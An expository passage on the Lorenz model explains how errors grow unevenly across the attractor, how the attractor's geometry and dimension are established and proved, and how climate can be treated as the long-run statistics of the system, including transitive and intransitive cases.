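The Lyapunov exponent is an average over an infinitely long trajectory, and the rate at which an error grows at a particular moment can be very different. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999), in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems*, measured how long a tiny error took to double from each of 65,536 starting states in the Lorenz model. Some errors doubled in less than 0.15 time units, while a few took more than 4. The doubling time depended more on the starting state than on the direction of the error.

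The errors doubled only where Z was fairly low, and in one region at high Z they never doubled. Smith and colleagues proved that the attractor, the set of states on which the model's trajectories settle, includes places where every sufficiently small error shrinks.

The equations show why. Let u, v and w be tiny errors in X, Y and Z. Their combined size changes according to

½ d(u² + v² + w²)/dt = −σu² − v² − bw² + (σ + r − Z)uv + Yuw.

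The first three terms on the right come from friction and conduction, and they always reduce the error. Only the last two can increase it, and both depend on the current state. They vanish when Z = σ + r, which is 38 here, and Y = 0. With the standard parameters, every small error shrinks as long as

(Z − 38)² + 3Y²/8 < 40.

Most peaks of Z in Lorenz's run meet this condition, so errors shrink briefly near the top of most circuits. When Z is lower, the factor (σ + r − Z) is large, so an error in the strength of the rolls quickly creates an error in the temperature contrast, which feeds back on the rolls.

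Because errors grow in bursts, 0.77 time units is a poor guide to when a given error will double. Smith and colleagues found that the average doubling time was longer than this, yet the average time to quadruple was less than twice 0.77. An error that has just doubled is often in a region of fast growth, where it soon doubles again. They warn against the common habit of inverting an average growth rate to get an average doubling time, which can give the wrong answer when growth is uneven.

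Small errors grow faster from some parts of the attractor than from others, which is useful to forecasters. In *Extended-range atmospheric prediction and the Lorenz model* (1993), Tim Palmer, a researcher at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, used the model as a simple picture of the circulation outside the tropics. His *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate* (1999) places the same small ring of starting states at three points on the attractor. The first ring hardly grows as it moves. The second spreads as it reaches the lower middle of the attractor, between the two sides, and the third spreads widely almost from the start. The three forecasts therefore differ in reliability even though their initial uncertainty is the same.

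The growth of an error can depend on the model's state only because the model is nonlinear. In a linear system with constant coefficients, the equation for an error does not contain the state, so the same error would grow in the same way from every state.

An error may also grow, shrink and grow again within one forecast. Palmer describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which a cloud of possible states first spread out, then tightened as it passed through the region of shrinking errors, and finally split in two. A single best estimate with an error bar would describe such a forecast badly, because the estimate might fall where there are hardly any states.

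Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, illustrates the practical side with the story of a builder he knew. The forecast gave a minimum of five degrees for the night, so the builder laid three thousand square yards of concrete, and a frost ruined it. Palmer imagines a world whose weather follows the Lorenz equations, with frost whenever the state is on one side of the attractor. Forecasters there run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. On some days every run ends in frost, so the builder should wait. On others the runs divide so widely that the forecasters can't tell whether there will be frost, and he should probably wait then too. The dangerous case is when the average of the runs indicates no frost but some runs end in it, because a forecaster who reported only the average would hide that risk from the builder.

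The spread of the runs shows in advance how predictable the day's weather is. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, draw the general lesson from the model that predictability varies and can itself be predicted. In one of their examples, the forecast crosses to the other side of the attractor with high confidence, so even a major change in the weather can be easy to forecast from some starting states.

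### What the butterfly talk asked

On 29 December 1972, Lorenz gave a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science whose title asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. He had earlier used a seagull to illustrate how a small disturbance can change the weather. Philip Merilees introduced the butterfly when he made up the title, because Lorenz had failed to provide one.

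In *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether two states of the real atmosphere that differ only by the immediate influence of one butterfly will usually, after enough time, differ by as much as the presence of a tornado. Nobody can test this directly, because once the butterfly has flapped, nobody can observe the weather that would have followed if it had not. Researchers instead compared pairs of computer simulations, treating one as the real weather and the other as a forecast from slightly wrong observations.

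Lorenz thought the evidence for instability was overwhelming, though not proof. In the simulations, small errors in the broad weather pattern doubled in about three days. Errors in fine details, such as the positions of individual clouds, doubled within hours or less. He also reported, with less certainty, that errors in the fine details spread to the broad pattern after a day or so.

Lorenz did not answer the question in the title. A butterfly disturbs only a tiny volume of air, and the methods that showed how errors intensify were not always suitable for showing how they spread from one place. One unconfirmed idea was that the disturbance would spread through turbulent air but not through calm air. Brazil and Texas are also in opposite hemispheres, and Lorenz thought it quite possible that an error could travel thousands of miles within the temperate latitudes of one hemisphere but not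 cross the equator. He attributed the bad forecasts of the time mainly to gaps in observations of the broad pattern, incomplete knowledge of the physics, and approximations in the models, rather than to butterflies.

In popular culture, people have mostly taken a different message from the title of Lorenz's talk. *Understanding the Butterfly Effect* (American Scientist, 2017) describes how people use the term "butterfly effect" to stress the outsize importance of tiny events, as Robert Redford's gambler does in the film *Havana*. Lorenz had tried to prevent this reading at the start of the talk. He said that if one flap can help to produce a tornado, so can every earlier and later flap by the same butterfly, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of much more powerful creatures, including people. He added that if a flap can help to produce a tornado, it can equally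 well help to prevent one.

The two-line rule shows what he meant. Suppose a value above 0.9 counts as a storm. Starting from 0.300 gives 0.800 at step 8, which is not a storm. Starting from 0.301 gives 0.944, which is a storm, but starting from 0.302 gives 0.688, which is not. The effect of adding 0.001 therefore depends on the exact value it is added to. In the atmosphere, a butterfly's flap would likewise be one of countless details on which the outcome depends, while the tornado's energy would come from the surrounding air.

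Lorenz then proposed that, over the years, such tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes and other weather events occur, but at most change their order.

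## The attractor: the states the system settles onto

If tiny disturbances change the order of weather events but not how often they occur, something must limit the effect of growing errors. In the Lorenz model, trajectories stay within a bounded region, and any cloud of starting states shrinks in volume as it moves.

To see why trajectories cannot travel far, let s be the distance of a state from the point (0, 0, 38), where 38 is r + σ. The three equations then give

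½ d(s²)/dt = −10X² − Y² − (8/3)(Z − 19)² + 2888/3.

Only the final constant can push the state outward, and the other terms outweigh it far from the centre. Every trajectory therefore enters a ball of radius 40 around the centre and stays there. Lorenz proved a more general version for systems in which dissipation exceeds forcing once the motion is strong enough.

To derive the constant rate at which volumes shrink, he treated the motion through phase space as if it were the flow of a fluid. A small cloud of states expands or contracts at a rate equal to the divergence of that flow:

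∂X′/∂X + ∂Y′/∂Y + ∂Z′/∂Z = −σ − 1 − b = −41/3

The nonlinear terms drop out because −XZ in the equation for Y′ does not contain Y, and XY in the equation for Z′ does not contain Z. A volume V therefore shrinks at the same rate everywhere, following V(t) = V(0)e^(−41t/3). Lorenz took 0.7 time units as a typical circuit and found that one circuit leaves 0.00007 of the original volume. Over a full time unit the volume shrinks almost a millionfold, a rate that Tucker (2002) calls "quite extreme" in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*.

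A cloud can lose volume and still get longer. The Lyapunov exponents imply that over 0.7 time units the cloud stretches on average about 1.9-fold in one direction, keeps its length along the trajectory, and shrinks about 27,000-fold in the remaining direction. Dividing 1.9 by 27,000 gives Lorenz's 0.00007. The cloud becomes a ribbon that keeps getting longer and thinner, and it has to double back because it can't leave the ball.

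The two-line rule for successive peaks of Z shows this in its simplest form. It stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length, then folds it in half. Stretching moves neighbouring values apart, so errors can grow at every step. Folding keeps every value between 0 and 1 and brings together distant values such as 0.3 and 0.7, which both lead to 0.6.

### From two surfaces to infinitely many

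To work out the shape of the region where trajectories end up, Lorenz used the values of X, Y and Z printed at every fifth step of a 6,000-step run. Over much of the range, Y and Z together determined X, but elsewhere they allowed two values of X. The states therefore seemed to lie on two surfaces, one for the loops around each steady state, which merged where Z was low. Trajectories that began far away soon joined the same surfaces. Each steady state had a hole around it, and a trajectory that left a hole could never re-enter it.

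Two surfaces made of trajectories cannot merge, because exactly one trajectory passes through each state. Lorenz concluded that the surfaces only appear to merge. States that differ in the direction of strongest squeezing approach each other so fast that their values soon look identical when printed to one decimal place, but the states never meet.

If the surfaces stay distinct, there must be more than two of them. Where they seem to merge, two sheets lie almost on top of each other. The flow carries both sheets around each steady state, so each of the original surfaces is really a pair, and where the two pairs come together there are four sheets. Following those four around another circuit gives eight. Lorenz concluded that there is "an infinite complex of surfaces", each extremely close to one of the original two.

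He compared the points where a straight line crosses these sheets to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose decimal digits are all zeros and ones, such as 0.1101… Each number's digits give the history of the trajectories on the corresponding sheet. The first digit is 1 if the latest circuit was around one steady state and 0 if it was around the other. The second digit describes the circuit before that, and so on. There are as many of these numbers as there are numbers between 0 and 1, because the same digits can be read as binary. Yet their total length is zero. The first n digits allow 2ⁿ possibilities, each covering an interval of length 10⁻ⁿ, so the total length is at most (1/5)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n increases.

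A stack like this has a dimension between that of a surface and that of a solid. Dimension can be measured by counting the number N of small cubes of side ε needed to cover a shape. Halving ε multiplies N by four for a surface, which has dimension 2, and by eight for a solid, which has dimension 3. In general, N grows like 1/ε^D as ε shrinks, where D is the dimension and need not be a whole number.

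The exponents give an estimate of D for the Lorenz model. After a time t, the flow has turned a cube of side ε into a slab whose sides are roughly εe^(0.906t), ε and εe^(−14.57t). Now cover the slab with cubes as small as its thinnest side. This takes e^(14.57t) cubes along the middle side and e^((0.906 + 14.57)t) along the longest. Making the cubes smaller by a factor of e^(14.57t) has therefore multiplied their number by e^((0.906 + 2 × 14.57)t), which means that

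D = (0.906 + 2 × 14.57) / 14.57 = 2 + 0.906/14.57 ≈ 2.06.

This is the Kaplan–Yorke formula. It treats average rates as if they applied everywhere, so an independent check is useful. Faranda, Messori and Yiou (2017), in *Dynamical proxies of North Atlantic predictability and extremes*, estimated the dimension without using the exponents. They took about 75,000 states along a computed trajectory and measured how the number of close returns to each state changes with the distance that counts as close. The average dimension was again 2.06, matching an earlier value by Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia. The dimension is only slightly above 2 because the squeezing is much stronger than the stretching, which is also why Lorenz's printout appeared to show ordinary surfaces.

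### From a computed picture to a theorem

Lorenz did not use the word "attractor" in 1963. He wrote of limiting trajectories, which another trajectory repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to. David Ruelle and Floris Takens introduced the term "strange attractor" in a 1971 paper on turbulence. Chazottes and Monticelli (2022), in *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics*, explain that such a set is strange because it is not a point, a closed loop or, in general, a smooth surface. They add that physicists and mathematicians took almost ten years to notice the importance of Lorenz's paper, even though one of its reviewers was Stanislaw Ulam, a pioneer of computer experiments in mathematics.

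Nobody had yet proved that the equations have such an attractor. The irregular motion might have been a very long transient that would end in a periodic loop, and running the computation longer could not rule this out. Lorenz had pointed out that a computer storing a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states. If a computed solution stays within bounds, it must eventually repeat, whatever the true solution does.

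In the 1970s, John Guckenheimer and others defined an artificial flow, the geometric Lorenz model, constructed to have the properties that the computer pictures suggested (Tucker dates the first such attempt to the late 1960s). In this model, a square lies across the flow. Trajectories that start on the square go around and return to it, except those that start on a line through its middle, which converge to the state of rest. The flow stretches the half of the square on each side of this line in one direction, squeezes it in the other, and returns it to the square as a thin strip.

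The model assumes that states differing only in the squeezed direction have the same future in the other direction. One can then ignore the squeezed direction and study a rule for a single number, much like Lorenz's rule for the peaks of Z. If the graph of this rule is steeper than √2 everywhere, one can prove that small errors grow exponentially and that almost every starting value produces a sequence that eventually comes close to every point of the interval.

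All this was true of the artificial flow, and most people in the field believed it was also true of Lorenz's equations. In the fourteenth problem on his list for the twenty-first century, the mathematician Stephen Smale asked whether the equations behave like the attractor of "Williams, Guckenheimer, and Yorke", although James Yorke had not worked on the geometric models. According to Tucker, Yorke had written his name on his copy of Lorenz's paper before faxing it to colleagues, who came to associate him with the attractor.

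Warwick Tucker proved that the answer to Smale's question is yes. Chazottes and Monticelli date the proof to his 1998 doctoral thesis, and the full version appeared in 2002. The proof relies on a computer. Computed trajectories of the system soon become inaccurate, but Tucker never needed to know where a trajectory would be after a long time.

Tucker covered part of the plane Z = 27 with small rectangles and had the computer follow each of them for one circuit, until it came back to the plane from above. The program replaced each number with an interval, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value had to lie between them. When a rectangle grew too large, the program split it and followed the pieces separately. At the end of the circuit, Tucker had a set of overlapping rectangles. He knew that each trajectory had landed in one of them, but not exactly where.

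All of these rectangles lay inside the region he had started with. A trajectory that starts in the region therefore returns to it after one circuit, and by the same argument after every later one. Rounding errors can't build up over many circuits, because the computer calculates only one and the rest follow by deduction.

This shows that trajectories stay in the region, but they might still settle into a loop there. To rule this out, Tucker gave each rectangle a narrow cone of directions and checked that the flow carries every direction in it into the cone of the rectangle where it lands. He also calculated a minimum for how much the flow stretches lengths in those directions. In some large regions a single circuit shrinks everything, which agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that errors on the attractor sometimes shrink. The proof still holds because stronger stretching on other circuits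 makes up for this shrinking.

A short line of states gets longer as it circulates, but the trajectories that run into the state of rest can cut it in two. If the pieces were cut again before they had doubled in length, only what Tucker calls "a fine dust" might remain. His bounds show that a short piece always more than doubles in length between cuts. The larger piece therefore keeps growing until it spans the region, and small differences end up spread over the whole attractor.

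The computer could not handle trajectories that pass very near the state of rest, where the motion becomes extremely slow. Tucker stopped the program there and switched to coordinates in which the equations are almost linear, so he could estimate the passage by hand.

His theorem states that, at the standard parameters, the Lorenz model has a strange attractor, which survives small changes in the coefficients. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, certified the computations in his proof with an algorithm verified in the proof-checking system Isabelle/HOL. According to *Stochastic and statistical stability of the classical Lorenz flow under perturbations* (Gianfelice, 2023), there is also a second proof. It is therefore possible to state exactly which states can occur in the long run, even though the state itself can't be forecast far ahead.

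### Weather as a position on the attractor

Lorenz later defined the attractor as the states a system "can assume or approach again and again" (quoted by Faranda and colleagues). Most conceivable states are not on the attractor. At step 1882 of Lorenz's run, for example, X, Y and Z were 14.6, 7.4 and 41.3. The model could be started with the same Y and Z but with X = 0, which would mean a motionless fluid with a strong temperature contrast between neighbouring columns. The trajectory would then reach the attractor within a circuit or so and never return to anything like that state.

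In this model, the weather at a given moment is a position on the attractor, and a forecast is a prediction of a later position. An error in the starting state disappears almost at once if it only moves the state off the sheets, in the direction of squeezing, but an error along a sheet can grow until the forecast is on the wrong side of the attractor. Even a forecast that is wrong in this way describes weather that the model produces at other times.

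The same idea is appealing for the real atmosphere. One could enter a hurricane over the South Pole into a weather model as a starting state, but forecasters don't need to allow for one in next week's weather. It is much harder to establish whether the atmosphere has an attractor in the strict sense.

### The search for the atmosphere's attractor

Lorenz's proof that trajectories stay within bounds also applies to many simplified models of the atmosphere, provided they have a finite number of variables and constant forcing. The trajectories of such a model must approach some set of states, but the proof doesn't show how complicated that set is. In the 1980s, several researchers thought they could find out from observations, and that the set was surprisingly simple.

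Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) used the isotope record in deep-sea cores, which reflects changes in climate over the past million years. They argued that such a record alone is enough to determine key properties of the climate system, and they reported an attractor. A low dimension would have been exciting because a few variables might then be enough to describe the ice ages.

The method, from Grassberger and Procaccia, combines each value in a single series of measurements with several later ones, such as those one, two and three days afterwards, and treats each combination as a point in a space with one dimension per value. It then counts the pairs of points within a distance r of each other. If the number grows like r^D, D is an estimate of the dimension. As one adds more values to each combination, D keeps rising for random data, which spread out into every available dimension, but stops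 rising at the attractor's dimension for data from a low-dimensional attractor.

Other claims soon followed, and Weber, Talkner and colleagues list several in *Search for Finite Dimensional Attractors in Atmospheric Turbulence*. A core covering 800,000 years gave a dimension of 4.4. Three studies of daily weather records gave 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8. Wind speeds averaged over ten seconds gave 7.3.

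Grassberger himself rejected the first of these claims in 1986, mainly because Nicolis and Nicolis had used too few data points. Telling apart ten positions in each direction takes about a thousand points in three dimensions, but ten million in seven. With fewer points, hardly any pairs are close together, and that alone can make the estimate of D level off.

Weber and colleagues therefore collected far more data. In early 1993, they put an ultrasonic wind gauge on a mast on the roof of a three-storey building in Switzerland and recorded the wind about 21 times a second. Each of their four records lasted five or six days and contained roughly ten million values. The estimated dimension kept rising up to the largest combinations they could use, which had twelve values each. It rose more slowly than it should for perfectly random data, but so did the estimates for random series they generated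 with the same length and variability. The slower rise was therefore not evidence of an attractor, because a limited record of noise can easily look simpler than it is. They concluded that any attractor behind their measurements must have a dimension of at least six. The test could not show whether such a higher-dimensional attractor existed, and because it concerned gusts near the ground, it does not directly contradict claims about ice ages.

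More recently, researchers have stopped looking for a single low dimension. Faranda and colleagues used their method of counting close returns on daily maps of air pressure over the North Atlantic and Europe from 1948 to 2015. The dimension changed from day to day, from about 3 to about 20, with an average of 13. Low values often coincided with well-known storms, and high values with blocked flow, in which the usual westerly winds are interrupted. High values also went with a wider spread among ensemble forecasts, but the correlation was only 0.2. The spread was more strongly correlated, at 0.42, with how briefly a pattern tended to persist. Faranda and colleagues state that 13 is not the dimension of the global climate's attractor, because pressure maps contain almost no information about smaller features.

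Messori later helped to show that part of this variation arises because an estimate of dimension from close returns also depends on how densely the data cover the neighbourhood of a state. On the Lorenz attractor, the estimate rises near the outer edges, where trajectories seldom pass, although the sheets are as flat there as elsewhere. Platzer, Chapron and Messori (2025), in *Disentangling density and geometry in weather regime dimensions using stochastic twins*, tested for this effect in winter maps of the flow about five kilometres up, again over the North Atlantic and Europe. They generated random data that covered the space of possible maps about as densely as the real data, but with the same number of dimensions everywhere.

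The random data reproduced at least a quarter of the variation in the estimates. They also reproduced the drop in dimension when the flow comes close to one of its recurring patterns, which researchers had taken as a sign that the atmosphere becomes simpler at such times. The dimension averaged about 7 for the real maps and 9 for the random ones, so the real atmosphere is somewhat more constrained, as expected of a system that follows physical laws. But the earlier average for the same part of the world was 13, so these figures depend heavily on the variable and how it is processed.

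Nobody has measured the dimension of the whole atmosphere's attractor, and the low values from the 1980s are not credible. The distinction between weather and climate would hold for an attractor with thousands of dimensions as well as for one with 2.06, as long as the system keeps returning to the same set of states. Tucker proved that the Lorenz model has such a set, but its existence for the atmosphere is an assumption. Strictly speaking, that assumption can hold only while the forcing stays the same or repeats regularly, as it does with the seasons.

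## Climate as the statistics of the attractor

The states on the attractor cover every kind of weather the Lorenz model can produce in the long run, but they do not show which kinds are common and which are rare. The invariant measure does show this, because it is the probability distribution that gives the share of time a trajectory spends in each part of the attractor.

"Invariant" means that the motion leaves the distribution unchanged. If a million copies of the model start with their states scattered over the attractor in proportion to these shares, each region will hold the same fraction of them at any later time. Every copy moves, but as many enter each region as leave it.

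We can find an invariant measure of the two-line rule for successive peaks by hand. The values that land in an interval of length h come from two intervals of length h/2, one below one half and one above it. If the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share h/2 + h/2 = h of them lands in the interval, so they are still spread evenly after the step, with an average of one half.

Other distributions also stay the same under this rule. A sequence that alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 always spends half its time at each value, so its average is 0.6. But the starting values that lead to cycles have a total length of zero between 0 and 1. From almost every other start, the sequence spends equal time in intervals of equal length. Mathematicians call a measure with this property physical, because an experimenter will observe it without choosing a special start.

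Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut, in *The Lorenz attractor is mixing*, state the condition for the Lorenz model. A measure μ is physical if

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ h(X, Y, Z) dt → ∫ h dμ  as T → ∞

for almost every starting state near the attractor and every continuous function h. The left side is the average of h along a single run, and the right side is its average over the attractor, weighted by μ. If h is simply Z, both sides give the mean of Z. If h is 1 where Z is above 40 and drops quickly to 0 below that, they give very nearly the share of time that Z spends above 40.

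### Why almost any start will do

Lorenz already had part of this idea in 1963. A trajectory without transients keeps returning close to every state it has visited, and he noted that in this sense, at least, its long segments are statistically similar. This is a weaker property than having a climate, because a trajectory could return to a region endlessly while the share of time it spent there kept drifting up and down.

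A stronger result comes from the artificial geometric models. According to *Rapid mixing for the Lorenz attractor and statistical limit laws* (2013), earlier work had shown that their attractors each have exactly one physical measure, and Tucker's theorem extends this result to Lorenz's own equations. To construct this measure, mathematicians ignore the squeezed direction and start with the rule for the single number that remains. This rule has an invariant distribution similar to the even spread of the two-line rule, but not exactly even. The distribution counts all circuits equally, but some take longer than others, so mathematicians weight each circuit by its duration to get shares of time.

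For the standard parameters, the exceptions covered by "almost" are the three steady states, infinitely many periodic loops, and all the states whose trajectories converge to one of these, according to Goluskin (2016) in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*. Each steady state or loop can have its own averages. Goluskin compared 1,424 loops with a chaotic run, and for every average he examined, some loop or steady state gave a higher or lower value than the chaotic run. But the exceptional starting states fill no volume, and the loops and steady states are all unstable, so a trajectory that narrowly misses one soon moves away and joins the chaotic motion.

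A system can have stable long-run averages without being chaotic. The hour hand of a clock spends equal time in each hour of the dial, wherever it starts. If many hands start close together, they stay close together, so a forecast of their position never gets worse. A forecast loses all its value only if the system has a further property, called mixing. In a mixing system, if many trajectories start in a region A of the attractor, the share of them that are in another region B after a time t approaches μ(B) as t grows. Since μ(B) is the share of time that a typical trajectory spends in B, knowing that a trajectory started in A eventually stops helping to predict whether it is in B.

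It was not obvious that the Lorenz model mixes. Errors along a trajectory do not grow on average, so trajectories might have kept a common rhythm, like the clock hands, even while they spread over the sheets of the attractor. Luzzatto and colleagues ruled this out using the state of rest. The closer a trajectory passes to it, the longer its circuit takes, without limit. If there were a common rhythm, trajectories that passed closer and closer to the state of rest would have to return at nearly the same point in the rhythm. Instead, their return times increase continuously without limit, so they return at every point in the rhythm.

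Luzzatto and colleagues left open how fast the mixing happens. *Rapid mixing for the Lorenz attractor and statistical limit laws* proves that the influence of the starting state fades faster than any power of time. Araújo and Melbourne (2015), in *Exponential decay of correlations for nonuniformly hyperbolic flows*, then showed that it fades exponentially, at least as fast as Ce^(−ct) for some positive constants C and c. The theorem does not give the size of c, so it cannot be used to calculate how many time units a forecast will last.

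### Averages from the equations

Two runs of the Lorenz model that start a thousandth of a unit apart have clearly different values for every variable after about ten time units. Over a long enough time, though, X averages 0 and Z averages about 23.55 in both runs.

The value for X follows from symmetry. Reversing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged, so the mirror image of the physical measure is also a physical measure. Only one physical measure exists, so it is its own mirror image, and positive and negative values of X balance. Over a long time, the rolls spend equal time turning in each direction.

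Goluskin computed the value for Z by following a chaotic trajectory for ten million time units, in steps of 0.001, during which it made more than 13 million circuits. On average, Z was 0.87223 times its steady-roll value of 27.

Once the mean of Z is known, others follow from the equations. Two of the rates of change are

½ d(X²)/dt = −10X² + 10XY

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

Because X and Z stay within bounds, X² and Z can change only by a limited amount, however long the run. Dividing that change by an ever longer time gives an average rate of zero. With angle brackets for long-run averages, the two equations become

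⟨X²⟩ = ⟨XY⟩ = (8/3)⟨Z⟩ ≈ 62.8.

The square root of 62.8 is about 7.9, so X is typically about 8 units above or below zero. In the steady rolls, this distance is 8.5.

The same step applied to Y² and Z² gives ⟨Y²⟩ = b(r⟨Z⟩ − ⟨Z²⟩), and combining this with the line above gives

⟨(X − Y)²⟩ = b[(r − 1)⟨Z⟩ − ⟨Z²⟩].

An average of squares cannot be negative, so ⟨Z²⟩ is at most (r − 1)⟨Z⟩. The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so ⟨Z²⟩ is also at least ⟨Z⟩². Therefore ⟨Z⟩ cannot exceed r − 1, which is 27 at the standard heating. Goluskin credits the first proof of this bound to Malkus.

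The bound also limits heat transport, because XY represents the heat that the rolls carry upward, and its average is b times the average of Z. Under the same heating, no motion in this model can carry more heat over the long run than the steady rolls do. The chaotic motion carries about 87 percent as much. The same inequalities limit the spread of Z around its mean. Because that mean is 23.55, the standard deviation is at most about 9.

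All this describes the model's climate, and none of it requires knowing where any trajectory goes. But the average of 23.55 had to come from a long run because, as Goluskin notes, such averages on chaotic trajectories cannot be calculated exactly. Lorenz (1964) met the same difficulty in *The Problem of Deducing the Climate from the Governing Equations*. He looked for the long-run mean of a single variable in an equation with one adjustable parameter. Analysis sometimes gave him the answer when the system was periodic, but it generally failed when the system was nonperiodic, and he had to run the equation on a computer and take the average. Each run gave the climate for only one value of the parameter.

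### How long the run has to be

Short runs give unreliable averages. In Lorenz's printout, the system made 26 circuits between steps 1722 and 3625, 13 on each side, which is exactly the long-run proportion. That was partly luck, since the count had been 13 to 8 five circuits earlier.

Under the two-line rule, the average of n successive values typically differs from one half by 0.29/√n, as it would for n random numbers between 0 and 1. The typical error is therefore 0.029 after 100 steps and 0.0029 after 10,000. The error shrinks at this rate because successive values are uncorrelated, since M and 1 − M, which are equally far from one half on opposite sides, lead to the same next value.

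Araújo and Melbourne showed that averages in the Lorenz model converge in the same way. If we read a smooth quantity such as Z once per time unit and add up its departures from the mean, the running total behaves like a sum of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After n readings, the difference between the two sums is little more than the fourth root of n, so the error of the average still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Statistical properties of Lorenz like flows, recent developments and perspectives* (2014) surveys related results, including estimates of how rarely the average over a long run is far from the true mean.

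As a reasonable rough guide, we can treat readings of X one time unit apart as independent. The average of X over T time units then typically differs from zero by about 8/√T, which is 0.8 after 100 time units, 0.08 after 10,000, and 0.0025 after Goluskin's ten million.

Every hundredfold increase in the length of a run makes its averages ten times as accurate. By contrast, making measurements more accurate by a given factor adds only a fixed amount of time to a forecast.

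Rounding errors are an obvious reason to doubt such a run. Computers usually carry about sixteen digits, and at the model's average rate of error growth, an error in the last digit becomes as large as the attractor after about 40 time units. For nearly all of a run of ten million time units, the computed state is therefore far from the true state for that starting point. The averages can still be right if the errors merely move the calculation from one typical trajectory to another. Gianfelice reviews proofs that support this idea. They show that when the equations change slightly and at random from one circuit to the next, the model still has long-run statistics, which approach the original ones as the changes get smaller. Rounding errors are not truly random, so these results are good evidence for the computed averages but do not prove them correct.

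### Following a cloud of starting states

A forecaster who knows the starting state only roughly must consider a range of possible states. With the two-line rule, we can calculate exactly how that range changes. Suppose the starting value lies between 307/1024 and 308/1024, with every value equally likely. As before, any value above 0.9 counts as a storm.

| Step | Possible values | Chance of a storm |
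|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2998 to 0.3008 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.375 to 0.406 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.75 to 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 10% |
| 11 and later | 0 to 1 | 10% |

The forecast for step 8 is far from exact but still useful, because a storm is four times as likely as usual. At step 9 a storm is impossible. From step 10 onwards, the possible values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of a storm at every step is 10 percent, which is how often storms occur in the long run. Anyone who knew the climate but not the starting value could make the same forecast for those steps.

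In the Lorenz model, the cloud goes through the same stages less neatly. *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014), a post on the climate science blog Science of Doom, reproduces an example from the mathematician Steven Strogatz that shows 10,000 starting states close together and their positions at times 3, 6, 9 and 15. The states separate quickly, but all of them remain on the attractor. At the average rate of growth, a cloud 0.001 units long would stretch to about 0.015 units by time 3, 0.23 by time 6 and 3.5 by time 9. By time 15 it would be far longer than the attractor is wide and would have folded back on itself many times.

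A forecast has lost its value when the cloud of forecast states matches the invariant measure. Lorenz described the same end point for weather models in 1975. As errors get larger, they grow more slowly, until they are as large as the error from using a randomly chosen realistic state as the forecast.

In the Lorenz model, once the forecast and true values of X have become unrelated, their average squared difference is twice the variance of X, or 2 × 62.8, so the typical final error is about 11.2. A forecaster who always predicted the mean, X = 0, would have a typical error of 7.9. Beyond a certain lead time, a single detailed forecast is therefore less accurate than the long-run average.

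The average is still an odd forecast here, because X = 0 means that the rolls have stopped, which happens only for an instant when they reverse. The whole distribution is more informative, because it gives the two directions of rotation equal chances and shows how strong the rolls usually are.

### One set of equations, several climates

So far, almost every starting state has led to the same long-term statistics. Lorenz asked whether this assumption was justified in *Climatic Determinism* (1968), whose abstract is quoted in Science of Doom's *Ghosts of Climates Past* (2013). He called a system transitive if its laws and external conditions, such as heating, determine a single set of infinitely long-term statistics. An intransitive system has two or more possible sets, and the starting state determines which one holds permanently.

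The Lorenz model can be transitive or intransitive, depending on the heating. At r = 28 it is transitive, except for a set of starting points with zero volume. When r is between about 24.06 and 24.74, steady convection and endless chaos are both possible. At r = 24.5, for example, steady convection has a mean Z of 23.5 and a mean X of 7.9 or −7.9, depending on which way the rolls turn. The chaotic motion has a mean X of 0, and its mean Z must be below 23.5, because the upper bound on mean Z is r − 1 and only steady convection can reach it. The same heating therefore allows three climates, and a run that starts in one of them will never reach the others, however long it continues.

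Just below 24.06, the motion can be irregular for a very long time before the rolls become steady, so someone who stopped the run too early would mistakenly report the statistics of a transient.

Laboratory fluids can be intransitive too. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, experimenters found that stirring the water in a rotating dishpan with a pencil could leave it in any of two or three flow patterns under the same external conditions, and nobody could predict which one.

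Evidence from the 1970s was mixed on whether the atmosphere is transitive. Farago (1978) cites studies suggesting that models of the atmosphere have a single stable solution, and that the real atmosphere therefore appears to be transitive. But some general circulation models, which simulate the global atmosphere, had settled into several different stable states.

Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues have more recently argued that weather is partly chaotic and partly regular, and that the regular part may be predictable further ahead. Their evidence is that chaotic and regular attractors coexist in larger versions of the Lorenz model. This is weak support, because under fixed heating a trajectory that settles on either attractor stays there, so a single atmosphere would be chaotic or regular rather than a mixture. The heating at which both attractors exist also changes as one adds waves to the model,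 as does the threshold for unstable rolls, so it's hard to say what any particular version implies for the real atmosphere.

### Climates that last a long time but not forever

Lorenz's third kind of system, the almost intransitive system, matters more in practice. It has only one set of statistics over infinite time, but its statistics over very long finite periods can differ greatly from one period to the next. In *Climatic Change as a Mathematical Problem* (1970), quoted in Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability*, Lorenz wrote that "extremely simple and also very complicated systems of equations" can behave in one way for a long time, change more or less abruptly, and then behave in another way for equally long.

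For example, a climate might have two regimes that are equally common in the long run, with one chance in a thousand each year of switching from one to the other. About 90 percent of centuries would pass without a switch. The averages for such a century would be steady and look trustworthy, but they would describe only one regime. Someone who lived through a switch might also look for an outside cause, such as a change in sunlight, when there was none.

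Lorenz pointed out in 1975 that if "climate" meant statistics over infinite time, the climate could never change, and predicting it would make no sense. He therefore preferred to define climate over a long but finite period, and thought there was no single correct length. Decades are relevant to farming, while the study of ice ages needs millennia or more. He found it difficult to call a fluctuation climatic if it completed its cycle within a year or two.

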